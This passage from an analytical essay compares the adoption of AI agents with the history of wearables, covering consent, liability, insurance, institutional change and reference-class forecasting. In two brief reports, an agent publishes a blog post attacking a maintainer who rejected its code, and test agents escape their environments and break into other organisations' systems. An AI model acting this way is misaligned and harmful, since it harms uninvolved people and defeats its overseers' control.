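Amazon is in a similar position to the Seattle café customers. Someone else's technology affects it without its consent, and it can't tell when that technology is present. The label Perplexity left out would have served the same purpose as the recording light on Meta's glasses. Unlike an ordinary bystander, though, Amazon has its own reasons to keep rival agents away. Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and show shoppers more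 advertisements. A website can also demand payment for access or try to detect agents by their behavior. Businesses may therefore settle such disputes by contract, which café customers can't do.

Individuals have less power to refuse agents. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would rather companies didn't use AI for customer service. Chatbots have improved a lot since, so the share may have fallen, but a customer's dislike matters little if the company no longer employs people to answer calls.

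Workers can sometimes refuse an AI agent's work. In February 2026 an agent submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project required a human contributor to be involved. By Shambaugh's account, the agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Whoever set the agent running was anonymous at first, so Shambaugh had nobody to confront, whereas a person filmed by a stranger in a café can at least see the stranger.

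Agents can also harm people and organisations that have had no dealings with them. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems, and California has sued the company, according to the Los Angeles Times. Because the agents were being tested, the break-ins are weak evidence of how often customers' agents will cause harm. They could still slow adoption of agents generally, because a few companies supply the models behind most agents and a court or regulator can restrict a model throughout its jurisdiction. Bans on camera glasses, by contrast, have mostly applied to individual venues.

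### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

If an agent buys the wrong thing or gives bad advice, somebody has to bear the loss. In a simple case decided in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made Air Canada pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

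A company is therefore likely to be liable for what its own agent tells customers, at least where courts follow the same reasoning. Liability is less clear when the agent belongs to the customer. The Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one visiting Amazon, which might suggest that the user is also liable for what the agent does there. But the judges were interpreting a law on computer access and set no general rule on liability.

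Rare, expensive errors are the hardest to plan for. Suppose an agent saves a firm $5 on each refund it handles, but one refund in 100,000 causes a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10 per refund, twice the saving. A firm that handles 10,000 refunds a year has a 74% chance of seeing no such error in three years, so it could easily conclude that the agent was safe.

Firms normally insure against rare losses like these. However, in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. Not every insurer will use them, but a firm can no longer assume that its ordinary policy covers an agent. Insurers have good reason to be wary, because they depend on losses at different firms being mostly independent. If thousands of firms use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands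 of claims in the same week. Toloka's finding about shared errors suggests that insuring firms that use different models would reduce this risk less than insurers might hope.

Glasses have led to privacy lawsuits, but they can't create liability by ordering the wrong goods or promising a refund, as an agent can. A forecaster who relied on the wearable record would therefore underrate liability as an obstacle to agents.

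### Do institutions set the pace?

A reliable, insured agent still has to fit into an organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that technologies spread much more slowly than inventors improve them. Electricity, one of their examples, had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked before they gained much from electric motors.

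Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, repeats an example from Kapoor and colleagues, in which AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If discovery took three years and trials took seven, even instant discovery would shorten the total only from ten years to seven. Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that the delay is fixed, and want institutions to redesign procedures like these. Neely, who advises organisations, raises the objection that redesigning them quickly can break controls that people later wish they had kept.

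The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI will overcome these obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, and Prospect, a British magazine, contrasts *AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo's forecasts of rapid change. Some evidence supports it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once AI's work passes the standard for a human employee, as already happened with Epoch AI's charts. An agent that can do a job exactly as an employee does can use the same software and follow the same instructions, so the workplace doesn't need to be redesigned for it.

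The 53% is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question, which requires no change from anybody else. The agents that Pan and colleagues studied fit the slower view better. Sixteen of the 20 teams built their agents around fixed sequences of tasks, often copied from an existing business process, and several had to narrow what their agent did because of older systems and security rules. Factory owners did roughly the same when they replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else unchanged.

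Organisations can also reorganise work around AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and clients who mention AI in a job advertisement may have had bigger projects anyway.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether the delay shrinks as AI improves. If a bank needs five years to change its approval rules however good the agents are, faster progress widens the gap between what agents can do and what the bank lets them do. The delay shrinks if better agents can write the new rules, test them and persuade the auditors. So far, agents have shortened it most for single steps such as making a chart, but there is little evidence that they have shortened it for whole procedures.

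The history of wearables offers little evidence here, because a consumer who buys glasses doesn't have to reorganise anything. The nearest parallels are the warehouse computers from Symbol and Vocollect, whose buyers could measure the time they saved. Builders of agents evidently look for similar conditions, since 80% of those with deployed agents told Pan and colleagues that they wanted higher productivity, and only 12% mentioned reducing risk. Reductions in risk take much longer to measure.

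### Does an agent have to beat the phone?

Glasses had to compete with the phone, but agents reach people through it, or through a browser or chat app they already use. A user who tries an agent once and goes back to doing things by hand has lost a few minutes and can try again after the next upgrade, whereas buyers who stopped using their Quest had to buy another headset to get a better one.

For any single task, though, an agent still has to improve on the familiar way of doing it. Suppose it takes 20 seconds to tell an agent what to do and 20 seconds to check and approve the result. Reordering dog food from a saved list takes perhaps 15 seconds, so using the agent would be slower however capable it is. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks faster than the user can, but that speed matters only when doing the task by hand takes longer than instructing the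 agent and checking the result.

Agents have the clearest advantage on tasks that people would otherwise skip. Few shoppers check whether a television they bought three weeks ago has become cheaper, so a Dot that does this is usually doing something the shopper would not have done. Wristbands succeeded in a similar way. In businesses, Pan and colleagues found that 26% of people who built deployed agents had no meaningful alternative to compare their agents with.

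Agents delivered through existing tools depend on the owners of those tools, who can withdraw access. Phone makers had little reason to stop anyone wearing glasses. Amazon runs the shop that Perplexity's Assistant needs and is developing a competing assistant, so it has a strong reason to keep Perplexity out.

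## How much should the wearable record change a forecast about agents?

Obstacles such as Amazon's objection to rival agents are hard to quantify. A forecaster could leave them out and adjust the total by how wrong similar forecasts have been. Psychologists call this the outside view.

### The outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Kahneman describes how he came across the idea in the 1970s. He had gathered a team to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israel's education ministry. After about a year he asked the members how long the rest would take, and their answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average.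 Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. The team finished the book eight years later, and nobody used it.

The team's first estimates were inside views because the members had extrapolated from the chapters they had already written. For his second answer, Fox ignored the details of their book and looked at what had happened to other teams. Kahneman calls the near-perfect accuracy of this outside view a fluke. He claims only that an outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. The forecaster then adjusts that baseline for anything special about the case.

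*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned this into a procedure for transport projects. The planner picks a class of similar finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how far they went over budget, and places the new project in that distribution. For railways, a planner who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget should add 40% to the estimate, and one who accepts only a 20% chance should add 57%. In 2004 consultants applied these figures to a tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million and got budgets of £357 million for a 50% chance of overrun and £400 million for a 20% chance. The promoter had allowed about £320 million.

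Demand forecasts are closer to adoption forecasts. Flyvbjerg reports that new railways attracted on average 51.4% fewer passengers than planners had forecast, a forecast ratio of about 2. Two of his warnings also apply to agents. A good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past.

### Three corrections to one forecast

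As an invented example, a forecast might be that in four years 100 million people will hand some of their work to an AI agent every week. The reference class could be IDC's headset forecasts from 2016 and 2017, its 2014 forecast for all wearables, or Omdia's 2025 forecast for AI glasses. Dividing 100 million by each class's forecast ratio gives a corrected forecast.

| Reference class | Horizon | Forecast ratio | 100 million becomes |
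|---|---|---|---|
| IDC's headset forecasts, 2016–17 | About 4 years | 9 to 19 | 5 to 11 million |
| IDC's forecast for all wearables, 2014 | About 4 years | 0.9 | 110 million |
| Omdia's forecast for AI glasses, 2025 | Under 4 months | 0.59 | 170 million |

The highest answer is more than 30 times the lowest, and the arithmetic is equally sound in every row.

Adjusting for the different horizons doesn't narrow the gap. If Omdia's error recurred every four months for four years, the 100 million would become more than 50 billion people, several times the world's population, so one autumn of surprising sales can't be extrapolated this way. The 170 million is therefore evidence only that a forecast for this kind of product can be too low.

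Mixing the classes doesn't settle the matter either. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes methods that give more weight to the past cases most like the new one. If a forecaster gives headsets 55% of the weight and the other two classes the rest, the median outcome is about 10 million. Lowering the headsets' share to 45% raises the median to over 100 million, and the wearable record can't show which weight is right.

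Narrowing the class also leaves fewer cases to compare. The review cites a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as researchers matched the projects on more properties, but less reliable because fewer projects were left. Flyvbjerg had 172 finished projects in his class for roads, but a class of consumer technologies that closely resemble agents would be almost empty. In a 2003 passage that Collins quotes in *The outside view*, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman wrote that choosing a class involves "both art and science", but for agents it depends mostly on judgment.

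The wearable record justifies a wider range. Flyvbjerg says his method moves the best guess towards the average of a reference class and widens the range of likely outcomes to match the spread in that class. For agents, the adjusted best guess depends on an almost arbitrary choice of class, but the spread is large whichever wearables a forecaster includes. Someone who put the likely range at 70 to 140 million should probably widen it to something like 10 to 200 million, and should be wary of any plan that works only near the middle.

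Cutting every forecast by a factor of ten would be a mistake too. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference-class forecasting screened out some dams that would have lost money, but also some that would have been worth building.

### Did the forecasters pick a technology that was bound to fail?

Face-worn computers make a good case study because the forecasts for them failed so badly, but choosing a case for that reason guarantees a large correction to forecasts about agents. Including wristbands and AI glasses removes some of this bias, and mobile phones show how much may remain.

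*Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) collected forecasts from the trade press of 1991 and 1992. One firm had expected 1.9 million Europeans to use the new digital networks by 1995, but over 7 million were using them by the middle of that year. Three others had expected between 11.5 million and 20 million mobile subscribers in Europe by 2000, and Europe already had 19 million in mid-1995. Kelly, who worked at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), also listed five new forecasts of worldwide subscribers in 2000, ranging from Motorola's 200 million to Ericsson's 350 million. ITU (2001) put the actual number at over 725 million.

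Those five forecasts have ratios between 0.28 and 0.48, over about five years. A forecaster using mobile phones as the reference class would therefore raise the invented 100 million to between 210 million and 360 million. Earlier forecasts were much further off. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, AT&T projected 900,000 American subscribers by the start of the 21st century. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* puts the number of American users in 2000 at 109 million, about 120 times as many.

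Phones needed factories, batteries and radio masts, so needing hardware doesn't by itself make forecasts too high. Kelly attributes the surge in growth to new operators, price cuts, the switch to digital networks and a market that widened from travelling professionals to households.

To avoid picking a reference class by its outcome, a forecaster has to choose it by something known in advance. One candidate is whether people already pay for what the product does. Phone buyers already paid to make calls and wanted to make them in more places, whereas few people were paying for anything that a headset replaced. By that test, an agent that handles a firm's invoices is more like the phone, and an always-on companion that suggests things to do is more like Google Glass, so a single correction for all agents would miss the difference.

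### How many independent cases are there?

IDC's seven long-range headset forecasts count as fewer than seven independent cases because one firm made them all. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, the forecasts are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, seven forecasts are equivalent to 7/5.8, or about 1.2. The headset record therefore counts as roughly one case, alongside one for wristbands and one for phones.

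The wearable record could still be informative if the forecasters' shared error had a cause that also affects forecasts about agents. Flyvbjerg argues that honest mistakes would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved, but errors in transport forecasts had done neither for decades. He blames both optimism and deliberate misrepresentation by people competing for funds. In *Delusions of Success* (2013), he criticises Lovallo and Kahneman for underrating misrepresentation, which he calls the "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started.

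Companies that sell agents are competing for money too, and Salesforce's goal of a billion agents by the end of 2025 looks like a result of that competition. But Motorola and Ericsson also had products to sell, and their forecasts for mobile phones were far too low. A seller's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to distrust its forecast, but we can't infer from it how large the error is, or always which direction it goes.

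### Can shipments correct a forecast of delegated work?

IDC counted shipments, whereas the invented forecast is for the number of people who delegate work every week. This difference probably makes the headset forecasters look more accurate. Most Quest buyers stopped using their headsets, so a forecast of regular users that assumed otherwise would have been even further off than a forecast of shipments.

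In practice, it helps to split the forecast into parts. Suppose the 100 million comes from a billion accounts, of which 25% are active every week, and 40% of those active users delegate work instead of just asking questions. If only 10% are active and 20% of them delegate, the same billion accounts yield 20 million. Shipment records can help to correct only the number of accounts. For the share who stay active, the closest evidence from devices is how few Quest and Rabbit R1 buyers remained regular users. Wearables offer no evidence about the share who delegate, because people did not use headsets to delegate work.

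### Does software spread faster because it needs no factory?

Agents run on devices that people already own, so they avoid an obstacle that every maker of smart glasses faced. The history of electric motors in factories is a reason not to expect too much from this advantage.

BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* reports that motors were driving factory machinery by the early 1880s but still supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Devine (1983) found that by 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, motors accounted for about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, once owners had reorganised their factories. Someone sceptical of electric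 motors would have looked right in 1900 and badly wrong by 1929, so even a well-chosen reference class can support opposite forecasts at different dates.

Broad averages partly support the view that newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies and found that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Digital technology can't be the whole reason, because Comin and Hobijn found that the lag had been shrinking throughout the previous two centuries.

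Neither average can correct a four-year forecast. An earlier version of the first study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), puts the standard deviation of the lags at 39 years, almost as large as the average, and attributes 54% of the variation to differences between technologies. The lags also include those of countries that adopted very late, whereas a hundred million people, about one person in 80, could all come from a few rich countries.

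Driverless cars are the closest precedent for software that acts among strangers. Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride services in 2021, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of these cars arrived on time, so a ratio of forecast to actual numbers can't describe either miss. Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. It gave up the requirement, which Musk kept, that the car be able to drive almost anywhere, and carried passengers only inside an area it had mapped and tested.

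### A list of conditions for one deployment

The wearable record is more useful for deciding what to ask about a particular deployment than for correcting an overall forecast. Most forecasters who overestimated smart glasses named the obstacles but did not adjust their numbers for them. To avoid this, a forecaster can describe a deployment precisely enough to check later, list the conditions it needs, and give each one a probability and a date. The forecaster can then find the slowest condition, ask whether the deployment could do without it, and write down which observation would change each estimate.

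Suppose a wholesaler receives 20,000 supplier invoices a year, or 80 every working day. A clerk spends five minutes on each one, checking it against the order and delivery record and scheduling the payment. The forecast is that by the end of 2028 an agent will do this work. It will pay the nine in ten invoices that match, without anyone looking at them, and pass the rest to the clerk. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and a finance manager could dispute each one separately.

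| Condition | Even chance by | Chance by end of 2028 | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely pays the wrong amount or the wrong supplier | Early 2027 | 90% | A trial on last year's invoices |
| The accounting software and the bank give the agent its own restricted login | Late 2027 | 85% | The bank's answer when asked |
| The agent costs less than the clerk's time | Already met | 97% | Token prices several times higher |
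| The insurer covers wrong payments, or the owner accepts the risk | Mid-2028 | 60% | The wording of the next policy |
| The auditor accepts payments that nobody approved | 2030 | 35% | A similar firm passing an audit this way |
| Nothing unforeseen stops the project | – | 80% | A new owner or a new accounting system |

The last row is there because divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies delayed Kahneman's textbook, and nobody could have predicted any of these events individually.

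If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all six is about 12%. That is probably a little low, since the insurer and the auditor will respond to some of the same evidence. Even if the insurer agreed whenever the auditor did, the chance would be only 21%.

The auditor's condition is the slowest to meet, but the firm can largely avoid it. A manager could release each day's payments as one batch, so that a person approves every payment. The firm could also reduce the insurer's risk by letting the agent pay only existing suppliers, up to $2,000 an invoice. If these changes raise the chances of satisfying the auditor and the insurer to 85% each, the chance of the whole deployment rises from 12% to 43%. The protection would come mainly from the limits on suppliers and amounts, because a manager who spends 20 minutes on 72 payments has 17 seconds for each and will miss most errors.

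The simpler version is still worth having. The clerk now spends 6.7 hours a day on invoices. With the agent, the clerk and manager together would spend an hour a day, including 40 minutes on the eight invoices that don't match. At $30 an hour, the firm would save about $42,500 a year. If tokens cost 50 cents an invoice, $32,500 would be left to cover mistakes. If a wrong payment costs $150 on average after the firm has recovered what it can, the firm breaks even at about 217 wrong payments out of 18,000, or 1.2%.

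This limit makes the first condition testable. On the simplest form of METR's curve, an agent with a 27-hour time horizon would fail at about 0.3% of tasks that take a person five minutes. But METR's tasks are mostly software, so the figure is only a rough guide to the error rate on invoices. A trial is easy to run because the firm already knows the right answers for last year's invoices. An agent with a 1.2% error rate would have only a 5% chance of getting 250 invoices right in a row, so a clean run would be good evidence that its error rate is lower. Three mistakes in 250 would put it at the limit, and the manager should then cut the 90% sharply.

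Some of these checks could change the forecast more than others. A perfect trial would raise the chance of the whole deployment only from 43% to about 48%. If the bank refused to give agents a login, and the probability of the second condition fell from 85% to 20%, the chance would drop to 10%. The manager should call the bank before paying for the trial.

The list is still an inside view, made by somebody who knows the project and may want it to succeed. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study, based on simulated decisions, in which combining a reference class with a model of the particular case produced a smaller forecast error than using either alone. The wholesaler could do something similar with its own history. If three of its last ten automation projects had started working on time, averaging that 30% with the list's 43% would lower the estimate to about 37%. Ten projects is a smaller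 class than Flyvbjerg would like, but they have much more in common with an invoice agent than headsets do.
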